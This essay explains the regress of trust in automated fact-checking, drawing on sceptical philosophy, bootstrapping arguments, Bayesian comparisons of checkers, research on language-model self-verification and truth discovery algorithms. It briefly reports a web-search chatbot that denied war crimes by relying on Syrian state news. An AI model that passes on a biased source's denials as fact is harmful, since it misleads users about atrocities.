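# Who verifies the verifier? The regress of trust in automated fact-checking

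## How checking a claim becomes checking its sources

Automated fact-checking uses computer programs to assess whether claims are true. Journalists do the same work by hand, either at a newspaper or magazine before it goes to print or at organisations such as PolitiFact, which rate what politicians have already said. Interest in automation comes from how slow this manual work is. To check one politician's boast about job growth, a journalist may have to find several sets of figures, judge how reliable each one is and compare them. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) puts the time at several hours or even days.

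A program that judges a claim by evidence has to get that evidence from a source, which may be wrong. So it needs a verifier, meaning any person, organisation or program whose output helps to judge whether a claim or a source is reliable. But the verifier may be wrong too. Checking a source therefore requires another source, which also needs checking, and this sequence is the regress of trust.

### From the claim to the source

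In an invented case, a news site reports that a town's tap water contains more lead than the law allows. A ratings site, whose staff grade news outlets, gives the news site a high grade for reliability. A page on a library's website recommends the ratings site. A resident of the town asks a fact-checking program whether the report is true.

The program first chooses which claim to check, because most of the dozens of sentences in an article are not worth checking. Guo and colleagues describe two tests that researchers use to choose claims. The first is whether the general public would want to know if the claim is true, and the second is whether readily available evidence could settle it. The sentence about lead passes both tests, while "Water is wet" fails the first and "I woke up at 7 am today" fails the second.

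The next step is retrieval, which in current systems means searching for documents and giving them to a language model as evidence. Some early programs skipped this step and judged a claim by its wording alone, which doesn't work against well-written falsehoods. Suppose the search finds both the news report and a statement from the water company that the supply is safe. Because these conflict, the program has to judge the sources. It then gives a verdict, typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and explains it. Guo and colleagues expect the explanation to go beyond a list of documents and show how the program used the evidence and what assumptions it made.

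The survey's framework has stages for detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification, but no separate stage for judging whether the evidence should be believed. This reflects how the systems were built. As of 2022, most of them implicitly trusted one source, either an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia or whatever a search engine returned. In such a system, "evidence" means what the chosen source contains and "true" means consistent with it, which is why the survey prefers the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". If the encyclopedia has the wrong figure for the legal lead limit, a program can correctly compare the claim with the encyclopedia and still give the resident a wrong answer.

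Two years later, Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, described the same habit as still typical. It is a reasonable simplification for studying the other steps, but not once the program searches the open web. Schlichtkrull assembled twenty questions, ten on controversial subjects and ten on known misinformation, and for each the first page of Google results included two documents that disagreed. One would expect conflict on such questions, so the result doesn't show how common it is in general. In a preliminary trial, one popular chatbot with web search denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

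So the program has to check its sources. In the water case, the news report is evidence that the water contains too much lead only if the news site is reliable on such matters. The news site's high grade is evidence of that only if the staff of the ratings site grade well. The library's recommendation of the ratings site helps only if whoever wrote it knew something about ratings sites. To find out, the program could look up the librarian.

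Each answer is itself a published claim that might be false, like the claim about the water. If anything, the questions get harder at each step, because a laboratory can measure the lead in a water sample, whereas "this ratings site is reliable" sums up many separate judgements about many outlets. The resident could skip the web pages and send a sample to the laboratory, which would be a much better check but would still mean relying on the laboratory.

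### The regress as an argument

Laid out in steps, the worry looks like this:

1. A fact-checker has reason to accept a claim on a source's evidence only if it has reason to believe that the source is reliable.
2. "This source is reliable" is itself a claim, and the fact-checker's only reason to believe it is evidence from some source.
3. So behind every source there must stand a source of evidence about it, and behind that one another (from 1 and 2).
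4. A chain of this kind either stops at a source with nothing behind it, or circles back to a source already in the chain, or never ends.
5. None of these chains gives a reason to believe what hangs from it.
6. So the fact-checker has no reason to accept any claim on a source's evidence (from 3, 4 and 5).

The argument is old. Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written in the second or third century CE, lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead a sceptic to suspend judgement. Three of them are the endless regress, the circle and the bare assumption. Philosophers call the choice between these three Agrippa's trilemma, after the earlier sceptic who supposedly devised the modes, or the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The general version depends on what Middlebury College's *The Agrippan Trilemma* calls the No Free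 Lunch Principle, the principle that if one belief is your justification for another, you must also have a justification for the first.

Premise 4 is the safest premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains, a chain of grounds must go on forever, return to the claim it set out to support, or stop at something else. All three can happen in the water case. The program may take the library page on trust. The librarian may have recommended the ratings site because it gives good grades to good outlets, such as the news site, which makes the chain circular. Or the program may keep checking each page against another until somebody's budget runs out, in which case it has in practice stopped at an arbitrary place.

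Sextus has several objections to stopping at an unproved assumption, and they apply fairly well here. If the resident may assume without proof that the library page is trustworthy, the water company may assume without proof that it isn't, and nobody else has more reason to accept one assumption than the other. And if it is acceptable to start from an assumption, the resident could skip the library page and simply assume that the water has too much lead in it. Most people find that absurd, and Sextus argues that assuming the thing on which the conclusion depends is no less absurd.

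Many philosophers think the argument fails, but they disagree about where. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sorts the replies into three families. Foundationalists deny premise 2. They say a chain can legitimately end because some beliefs are supported by something other than another belief, such as seeing the thing for oneself. Some foundationalists also deny premise 1, holding that a belief is justified if the process behind it in fact yields more truths than falsehoods, whether or not the believer has any evidence about the process. Coherentists deny premise 5 as it applies to circles, because they think a belief is supported by its fit with a whole network of others rather than by a single line of support. Infinitists deny premise 5 as it applies to endless chains.

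Each reply has a problem. Few philosophers accept infinitism, since it seems to require people to hold infinitely many beliefs, including some too complicated for them to understand. Coherentism has trouble with the paranoid person whose beliefs are consistent with one another but have lost contact with the world. The counterpart on the web would be a cluster of sites that endorse one another and are all wrong. A program that only reads documents has very little of its own to use as a foundation, even though foundationalism looks like the natural choice for a fact-checker. It cannot observe what the documents describe, and whatever it treats as basic came from its training data, a search engine or the people who built it. Premise 2 is almost literally true of such a program, and the foundation, if there is one, has to come from people or instruments outside it.

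Even if the argument works, it shows only that the claim at the end of a failed chain of support is unsupported, not that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who argues from Nostradamus that the world will end tomorrow. Recognising that this argument is terrible hardly forces anyone to suspend judgement about tomorrow, because there is other evidence. Likewise, finding that nobody can vouch for the ratings site is no evidence that the water is safe.

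### The problem of the criterion

A builder could replace the chain of recommendations with a test that gives every site a credibility score, a number for how far to believe its statements. This approach runs into a second ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) takes its formulation of the puzzle from Montaigne. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a procedure. To know that the procedure is a good one, we have to know that it separates the true from the false. And we can't know that unless we already know which are which.

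To find out whether the scoring program works, the builder runs it on sites whose reliability they already know. But to know that, they needed some way of scoring the sites. They could look for a good method of choosing between methods, but Chisholm points out that this only raises the same question about the new method, so the regress returns.

Chisholm sees three positions one can take. The sceptic says that neither the truths nor the method can come before the other, so nobody can get started. The "methodist" starts with a method and accepts whatever it delivers; a builder who decides at the outset to believe what most sites agree on is a methodist in this sense. The "particularist" starts with particular cases that seem plainly known and works out the method from them, as a builder does who begins with a few sources that everyone on the team relies on and asks what they have in common.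 Chisholm sides with the particularist. The complaint against methodism is that it begins with a sweeping generalisation for which it can give no reason, and that the generalisation tends to throw out good beliefs along with bad ones. (Hume's rule that knowledge must come from sensation ended up, on Chisholm's reading, casting doubt on trees and houses.)

Chisholm admits that this is a preference among bad options, since every answer begs the question against the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* is harsher about particularism, arguing that "we do know many things, after all" restates the assumption without defending it. Still, particularism has one practical advantage for software. People can inspect and argue over a short list of starting cases item by item and remove a bad entry without discarding the rest, whereas a bad general rule affects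 every case it is applied to.

### The regress reaches fact-checking

In December 2016 Facebook had just recruited fact-checking organisations to vet stories that its users reported as fake. The columnist Megan McArdle responded in Bloomberg View with a piece titled "Fact-Checking's Infinite Regress Problem", according to Andolfatto (2016) in *Can the blockchain kill fake news?*. The Bangor Daily News also ran the text as *In a world of fake news, who will fact-check the fact-checkers?* (2016). McArdle worries mainly about bias, because most political statements are half-truths that need context, and fact-checkers choose the context. If they check only clear-cut falsehoods, their biases matter less, but they leave most of the misleading material alone. It was Andolfatto, an economist, who spelled out the regress, arguing that appointing super-fact-checkers to watch the fact-checkers only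 raises the question of who watches the super-fact-checkers.

Officially, the Facebook programme later ended in the United States over this question. The global affairs chief of Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was ending third-party fact-checking there because the checkers had "their own biases", as Prospect's *No fact-checking means no free speech* recounts (the magazine found this reason unconvincing). Meta replaced the checkers with notes written by users, from which a consensus is supposed to emerge, though the same question applies to the users.

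Schlichtkrull's 2024 paper has the clearest statement of the problem for automated systems, which it presents as a limitation of its own proposal. It proposes that programs write media background checks, which are short texts on a source's ownership, funding, leanings and record that a reader or a language model can use to judge how far to trust it. In the water case, a check on the news site might mention who owns it and whether fact-checkers have found errors in it before. But the program has to get that information from what a language model learned in training or from documents it retrieves, and those may be untrustworthy too. Checking the background check would take another round of retrieval, which would itself need checking, and so on; "it's turtles all the way down", as Schlichtkrull puts it. The paper concludes that a background check can establish trust only insofar as the user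 already trusts some sources.

That conclusion is weaker than the sceptic's and more useful. It lets the chain stop, but only at something the user already relies on. A person's trust base is the set of sources, people or methods they rely on without checking further. If the resident's trust base includes the library, then the library's recommendation, the grade and the news report together support the claim about lead. Otherwise, the three pages give the resident no reason to believe it. Users have different trust bases and will want to check a different number of levels, so Schlichtkrull suggests letting them expand the checks themselves.

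### Reliable, justified, able to convince

"Can this source be trusted?" runs together three questions, and the regress bears on them very differently.

A source's reliability depends on how often what it publishes is true, whether or not anyone has checked. The regress therefore doesn't affect how reliable a source is. A news site with careful reporters is reliable even if no ratings site has reviewed it.

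Whether someone is justified in relying on a source depends on that person's reasons, so a person can be justified in trusting an unreliable source or unjustified in trusting a reliable one. A resident who has read the news site for ten years, and has often seen events confirm its reports, has good reason to believe it, even if a new owner fired all the reporters last month. A stranger who believes it because the logo looks good has no good reason, however careful the reporters are. The philosophers' dispute over premises 1 and 2 matters here. Chisholm cites Spinoza's view that we can know something without knowing that we know it. If that is right, a person can know things from a reliable source without first proving the source reliable.

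Whether the resident can show any of this to a doubter also depends on the doubter. The water company can reject the news site, then the ratings site, then the library, and then whatever comes next. The regress is strongest here because no rule obliges a determined doubter to accept any particular stopping point. Failing to convince such people is sometimes their problem, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against giving this answer too quickly on the particularist's behalf, because a starting point with no reasons behind it is unfounded even when nobody objects.

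A background check on the news site can therefore be accurate and still not help the resident, if the resident has no reason to believe the pages it draws on. A reason to believe them may settle the matter for the resident but not for the water company.

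## Whether a verifier's own record can show that it is reliable

The water company can reject the ratings site and the library, but a good record is harder to dismiss. Suppose the fact-checking program has given verdicts on ten thousand claims, and its log marks all of them correct. The log doesn't end the regress, even though it seems to remove the need for anyone to vouch for the program, because its value as evidence depends on who or what marked the verdicts. If laboratories and courts settled which verdicts were right, the log is good evidence, but we then have to ask whether the laboratories and courts are reliable. If the program marked its own verdicts, relying on the log is bootstrapping, which means using a source's own output, directly or in a circle, as evidence that the source is reliable.

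Most people sense that something is wrong with using a verifier's own record to show that it is reliable. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two decades about what the problem is, and the answer matters to people who build fact-checkers because it determines which tests are worth running.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

The standard example comes from a paper that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* goes through in detail. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge. She has no idea whether it is reliable, but she believes whatever it reads. She never puts a dipstick in the tank. One day she looks at the gauge and reasons:

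1. The gauge reads F.
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

She does the same on many other days, with other readings, and then adds:

4. The gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her belief in line 1 is justified. The gauge is also reliable, so her belief in line 2 is justified too. The remaining lines follow by ordinary logic and induction. Reliabilism therefore implies that Roxanne has learned that her gauge works. Vogel thinks she plainly hasn't, and concludes that the theory is wrong.

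It is hard to say which line is at fault. The step from 4 to 5 generalises from a sample, but the reasoning is just as bad without that generalisation. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes it by supposing Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so that a single "correct" reading settles the matter. Line 3 is hard to fault, since a gauge that reads F when the tank is full is right. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, considers whether small risks of error accumulate on the way to line 4, as they do for someone who believes each sentence of a long book but not that the whole book is free of mistakes. They do accumulate, but too slowly to explain what is wrong with the argument. A gauge that picked at random among five readings would have about one chance in ten million of being right ten days running, so anyone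 entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct is entitled to believe that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne has no information about the tank except the gauge, so line 2 is just line 1 with "the gauge reads" removed. In line 3 she is therefore comparing the gauge with itself. If the tank had been empty and the gauge had still read F, she would have gone through the same three lines and recorded another success. Line 2 might be reasonable to believe when she is deciding whether to stop for fuel, but she can't also use it as an independent check on the reading.

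Barnett illustrates this with a source that answers yes-or-no questions and is either always right or guessing, with even odds between the two. If nothing else favours either answer, the right confidence in what it reports is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. This is the source's expected reliability, the average of its possible accuracies weighted by how likely each one is. A careful user would give lines 2 and 3 a confidence of 75% each, and after a hundred days would be no more confident that the source is reliable. The bootstrapper gains confidence by rounding 75% up to "true" each time and then counting the rounded answers as successes.

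The same thing can go wrong with a source that deserves a good deal of trust. In another of Barnett's cases, Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% accurate, with equal probability, so he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead, he treats each reading as certain. After a hundred days he decides that the barometer has a flawless record and must be perfect.

Stewart Cohen named the wider problem "easy knowledge". *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) retells his example, in which Cohen takes his son to buy a red table and the son worries that the one in the shop is really white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't a white table under red lights. Each step follows, but the son has no more reason for confidence than before, because a white table under red lights would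 also look red. Cohen argued that this problem threatens any theory, including reliabilism, on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable.

### Alston on circular arguments

Alston had asked before Vogel and Cohen, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), whether anyone could show that the senses are reliable. The natural way is to compile a track record, but doing so relies on the senses. One person reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another goes to look with their own eyes, and after many such checks it turns out that, say, 97% of the reports were true. Setting up a camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Appealing to the successful predictions of science doesn't help either, because people find out whether a prediction succeeded by looking.

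Alston distinguishes two ways for an argument to be circular. An argument is logically circular, and therefore useless, if its conclusion is one of its premises. The track-record argument avoids this because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of the senses. But it is epistemically circular, because a person has to rely on the senses, at least in practice, to be entitled to those premises.

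Alston claims that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a tree ahead if it looks that way to them and they have no reason to think otherwise, even if they haven't first settled whether the senses are reliable. Then their premises about trees and goldfinches are justified, and they support the conclusion that the senses are reliable as any other sample would. A critic could insist that the person must first justify their reliance on the senses, but the critic could then ask for a justification of whatever condition this adds, and so on without end. Alston thinks that if these demands have to stop somewhere, we may as well accept the original justification without adding a condition.

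The argument can reassure a person who already relies on their senses and wonders whether that is reasonable, but it can't persuade someone who really doubts them, because that person won't accept the premises. By 1993 Alston was complaining that it offers "a stone instead of bread", in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test if crystal balls were reliable. People who ask whether a source is reliable usually want to tell good sources from bad ones, and a test that both pass doesn't help them do that.

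Circular support is harder to excuse for a fact-checking program than for the senses. Alston was defending sources he calls "basic", meaning that any otherwise good argument for their reliability has to use premises drawn from the source itself. Sight, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. A fuel gauge is not, because people can check it with a dipstick, and neither is a program whose verdicts they can compare with laboratory results or court records.

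### Trust first or test first

Some philosophers accept that Roxanne's procedure works. According to Titelbaum, James Van Cleve argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping ends up in scepticism, in which case bootstrapping may be the lesser evil. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) puts the puzzle fairly: if a method really is legitimate, why shouldn't someone use it to certify its own legitimacy? The trouble for a builder is the "if". A driver with a broken gauge can go through the same steps as Roxanne and come away equally assured. Reliabilism might be right about what knowledge is and still not give anyone a way to find out which sources are good. (Not all reliabilists accept Roxanne's result. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues that the problem depends on too crude a notion of "reliable".)

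However, a source's own output can reveal some unreliability. Alvin Goldman has suggested that if vision were unreliable in a random way, it would produce a mass of inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. Similarly, a builder can give a fact-checking program the same claim twice, or give it a claim and then the claim's denial. If the verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the builder needs no outside source to see it. Passing this test proves much less, because a program that took all its facts from one propaganda site could be perfectly consistent.

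A more moderate reply is that people may trust a source by default until they have a reason to doubt it. Wittgenstein compared certain assumptions to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. Crispin Wright built on this by arguing that people have an "entitlement" to rely on fundamental processes such as perception without having to earn it. Critics reply that this shows only that people can't get by without trusting perception, which is a practical reason to trust it, not evidence that it is accurate. The entitlement also doesn't extend to the gauge. On Wright's view, as Titelbaum explains, Roxanne would still need evidence that the gauge works.

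Extending default trust to gauges and fact-checkers runs into the difficulty with lines 3 to 5. If Roxanne may believe each reading by default, it is hard to see what stops her from concluding that the gauge has always been right. So default trust either doesn't cover these sources or allows bootstrapping again. Default trust also lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and a circular record can't restore it. A person who suspects that their colour vision is faulty can't settle the matter by looking at more colours. There is often a reason to doubt automated fact-checkers, such as the case of the chatbot that relied on Syrian state news to deny war crimes.

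Barnett defends a version of the opposite view, on which someone is justified in believing what a source reports only if they already have justification to believe that it is reliable. This blocks Roxanne's reasoning at line 2. But if the rule also applied to eyesight and memory, nobody could collect the evidence needed to satisfy it, and the problem of the criterion would return. Barnett thinks the promising way out is to apply the rule to external sources, like gauges and witnesses, but not to a person's own faculties. Philosophers may object that this line is arbitrary, but a fact-checking program is on the external side of it. The rule therefore seems to me the right one for building such a program, provided people can start from their own faculties.

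Titelbaum proposes that an investigation can't support a conclusion if it had no chance of undermining it, and calls such an investigation a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true and won't justify denying it in any case. In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. Every tale the jester tells happens to be true. The king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such tales either way, and Roxanne's log is the same kind of evidence.

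Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious could never return the answer "no" and yet seems a good way of knowing. Titelbaum's reply, which looks right, is that this process doesn't fit the definition because nobody begins it without already being justified in the conclusion. But the rule has another weakness, since a test can have a real chance of coming out badly and still be worthless. The arithmetic below includes an example of such a test.

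### Believing other people

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about testimony, meaning what we learn from what others say or write. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people believe witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. On this view, trust in testimony needs independent evidence. Thomas Reid disagreed, because he thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children could hardly learn anything otherwise. But even Reid wrote, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that if a man's honesty is in doubt, it would be ridiculous to ask him whether he is honest.

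C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) took Reid's side with an argument much like the one against Roxanne. No one has personally checked more than a small fraction of what they have learned from others. If Hume appealed instead to the shared experience of humankind, the evidence for trusting testimony would itself be testimony, because each person knows about that experience mostly from what others report.

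Elizabeth Fricker takes a middle position in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She argues that a hearer doesn't have to prove that testimony in general is reliable, but does have to watch for signs that the particular speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject. This is probably the most useful of the three positions for fact-checking, since it replaces a hopeless task with a manageable one. It is harder to apply to web pages than to people, because a reader can't see whether the writer is nervous, and a fluent falsehood may read exactly like a fluent truth. Reid's default is also less well supported for web pages, because it rested on a natural tendency to speak truthfully, which isn't obviously at work on sites that exist to sell something.

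### What a comparison with a second checker shows

Suppose a builder has a program, checker A, that labels claims true or false. A is either 90% accurate or 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, and the builder thinks these equally likely. Even if A is only 50% accurate, it may always give the same answer to a repeated question, so the consistency test wouldn't expose it. Before any testing, A's expected reliability is ½ × 90% + ½ × 50%, or 70%.

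To update on a test result, the builder multiplies the odds that A is good by the probability of that result if A is good, divided by its probability if A is a coin toss. If the builder compares A's verdicts with A's own log, they agree with probability 1 in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even however many agreements the builder counts. A bootstrapper who scored each agreement as a correct verdict would instead use a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Ten agreements would then raise the odds from even to about 357 to 1, although they are no evidence that A is good.

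The builder now adds checker B, which is known to be 80% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of A. If A is good, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. They also agree when both are wrong, because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the total probability of agreement is 0.74. If A is a coin toss, they agree with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that A is good by 0.74 ÷ 0.50 = 1.48, and ten agreements in ten claims multiply them by about 50. The builder can then be about 98% confident that A is good.

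The result depends heavily on how good B is:

| What the builder compares A with | Chance of agreement if A is 90% accurate | Chance of agreement if A is a coin toss | Odds that A is good after ten agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own log | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |
| A perfect checker | 0.90 | 0.50 | 357 to 1 |
| A checker that is 80% accurate | 0.74 | 0.50 | 50 to 1 |
| A checker that is 60% accurate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 4.4 to 1 |
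| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

The bottom row shows the worthless test that Titelbaum's rule permits. A could easily have disagreed with the coin and so failed the test, but a poor checker was no more likely to fail it than a good one. The bootstrapper gets the same number as the perfect checker, 357, because bootstrapping amounts to treating A as a perfect check on itself.

Even a good A would agree with an 80% accurate B on all ten claims only about one time in twenty. Seven agreements out of ten is more typical, and that raises the odds in A's favor to only about 2.2 to 1. At the typical rate of agreement, the builder would need around 33 claims to reach 50 to 1. Five agreements out of ten would make the odds nearly 4 to 1 against A.

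So the test relies on trust that the builder already placed in B. If the 80% figure came from comparing B with A, the builder is reasoning in a circle, as Roxanne did. The test also assumes that the two checkers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both are language models, since these often share errors.

"Transmits" is slightly too simple, because the builder doesn't have to be sure of B. Suppose B is also either 80% accurate or a coin toss, at even odds. Ten agreements still raise the odds that A is good to about 26 to 1, and the odds for B rise equally, since two checkers are unlikely to agree that often if either is guessing. But this works only because the builder has ruled out checkers that are reliably wrong. If A is as likely to be 10% accurate as 90%, and B as likely to be 20% as 80%, then ten agreements show that the two are alike but not whether they are both good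 or both bad. The same problem arises when many sources of unknown quality agree.

### Asking a language model to confirm its own verdict

An easy way to check a language model's verdict is to ask the same model whether the verdict is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model answers a question, receives the question again with its own answer, replies Y or N, and then gets a chance to correct itself. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses a finer measure. It converts the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

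This is a better test than Roxanne's, because the model can reply N. How strongly a Y supports a verdict depends on how often the model confirms its right verdicts and how often it confirms its wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a verdict has a 70% chance of being right and that the model confirms 95% of its right verdicts. If it also confirms 90% of its wrong ones, a Y raises that chance to 71%. If it confirms only half of its wrong ones, a Y raises it to 82%. The user sees the same Y in both cases. To find the two rates, researchers have to sort the model's replies by whether the original answers were correct. For that they need an answer key, a set of labels they treat as correct, which does the job that B did above.

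Asking the model whether it is reliable in general is a different procedure, closer to asking Reid's man if he is honest. Barnett describes an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor who thinks an islander equally likely to be either asks, "Are you a knight?" A knight will always say yes and a fool will say yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability of a knight from ½ to ⅔. This is some evidence, but most people would want more before believing somebody. Now suppose the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, who always answers wrongly. A knave also claims to be a knight, so a yes makes knights and knaves both more likely, and the islander's expected reliability stays at 50%.

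The experimental record on self-checking is mixed. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares results from arithmetic, commonsense, planning and coding tasks. Models that corrected themselves without help often did worse than before, sometimes because they changed right answers to wrong ones, while outside or stronger feedback improved the results in every case listed. Part of this difference is to be expected, because some of the outside feedback came from sound verifiers or from rules with access to the correct answer. Few fact-checkers will have feedback that good.

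Other results are more favourable. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-correction fixed more answers than it broke, although the models got worse at judging their answers over successive rounds. In one variant, the model writes questions about the facts and calculations behind its answer, then answers them without seeing the original answer. This should make the model less likely to copy a mistake from that answer, but it won't help if the mistake comes from training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and that the skill carried over to solutions from other models.

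A model's confirmation of its own verdict can be evidence that the verdict is right. To use it, a builder first has to measure how often the model confirms right verdicts and how often it confirms wrong ones, on claims whose answers come from a source other than the model. Rates measured on arithmetic problems may not hold for other kinds of claims, such as those about tap water.

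## Scoring sources by their agreement with one another

Comparing checker A with checker B worked because the builder already knew something about B. A builder who knows nothing about any source might still hope to learn from comparing the answers that thousands of websites give to the same questions. A site is probably reliable if most of its claims match those of reliable sites, and a claim is probably true if reliable sites make it. Because each judgement depends on the other, truth discovery algorithms estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together, using a record of which sources made which claims.

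Scoring sources by their agreement with one another doesn't quite give a builder credibility scores without a trust base, because each method relies on an assumption about sources in general. That assumption is easy to miss because it may appear only as a starting value in the code.

### From votes to credibility scores

The simplest way to combine sources is to count votes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, searched Google for the height of Mount Everest and found 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet among the top results. The first figure was the most common, but the survey takes the third to be right, because it came from Wikipedia. (So even this small example has a trust base.) Voting goes wrong here because it gives every source the same weight. Truth discovery algorithms instead adjust the weights as they go:

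1. Give every source the same credibility score.
2. Score each claim by the scores of the sources that make it.
3. Rescore each source by the scores of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores hardly change.

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2007, is the classic example. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, reimplemented it along with eleven other methods, starting every source at a score T of 0.8. T stands for the chance that a claim from the source is true. If sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of a claim's backers are wrong is the product of their values of 1 − T. TruthFinder takes logarithms to turn this product into a sum, then converts the sum into a confidence C for the claim:

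- σ(claim) = −Σ ln(1 − T), summed over the sources that make the claim
- C(claim) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γσ))
- new T(source) = the average C of the source's claims

The factor γ shrinks the sum to allow for sources that aren't independent. In the full algorithm, similar claims also support each other, so a bookshop listing two of a book's three authors gives some support to a shop listing all three. The example below leaves that out.

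Suppose four sites discuss a town's water. Site A says it contains 8 micrograms of lead per litre and site B says 20, while C and D don't mention lead. A says the town laid its pipes in 1950, and B, C and D all say 1972. This pattern of claims comes from *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022). Each site starts with a score of 0.8. To find a claim's confidence, subtract each backer's score from 1 and multiply the results together. With γ at 0.5, the confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the square root of that product. In the first round, a claim with one backer gets 1 ÷ (1 + √0.2), or 0.69, and a claim with three gets 1 ÷ (1 + √0.008), or 0.92. Site B made one claim of each kind, so its new score is the average, 0.80. The second round repeats the calculation with the new scores.

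| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Site B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Sites C and D | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "8 micrograms" (A) | | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| "20 micrograms" (B) | | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "1950" (A) | | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| "1972" (B, C and D) | | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The lead question began as a tie, but by the second round B's figure is ahead because C and D, which don't mention lead, agreed with B about the pipes. That is sensible if sites that are reliable on one subject are reliable on others, but less so if C and D are local history sites, which would be reliable on pipes and not on lead. Waguih and Berti-Équille point out that none of their twelve methods explicitly models what a source is expert in.

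The confidence scores are not probabilities, since the scores for 8 and 20 micrograms add up to 1.33 even though the water can't contain both amounts. In this simplified form, TruthFinder never scores a claim below 0.5, because a source that disagrees with a claim doesn't lower its score.

Other methods produce different scores from the same claims. Sums, for example, adds scores where TruthFinder averages them, then divides by the largest. Singleton and Booth calculate that on this pattern its final scores are 0 for A, 1 for B, and 0.71 for C and D. TruthFinder ranks B below C and D, but Sums ranks it above them because it favours sites that make more claims. Given this variety, Singleton and Booth propose axioms that any reasonable algorithm should satisfy, much as election theorists do for voting systems. They prove that no algorithm can satisfy a certain combination of these axioms, and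 find that Sums fails some of the more fundamental ones. Their framework assumes that sources act in good faith and don't copy, so these difficulties arise even when nobody is trying to fool the algorithm.

A single score per source can also hide what kind of mistakes the source makes. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one site lists only the first actor in a Harry Potter film, and another lists two real cast members plus Johnny Depp, who wasn't in it. Both sites score one half on the paper's measure of accuracy, but the first only leaves actors out, so the names it does list are safe to believe. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate separately how often each source omits truths and how often it adds falsehoods.

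### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google ran this kind of loop on 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Sixteen extraction programs had pulled these facts from more than two billion web pages.

The extraction programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so a simple algorithm would have counted the programs' mistakes against the sites. In the paper's illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two omit it. Five extraction programs of mixed quality return "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. The Google model estimates separately whether a page contains the claim a program reports and whether that claim is true. Three of the programs mostly agree, so the model gives less weight to the other two and assigns "USA" a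 probability of 0.995.

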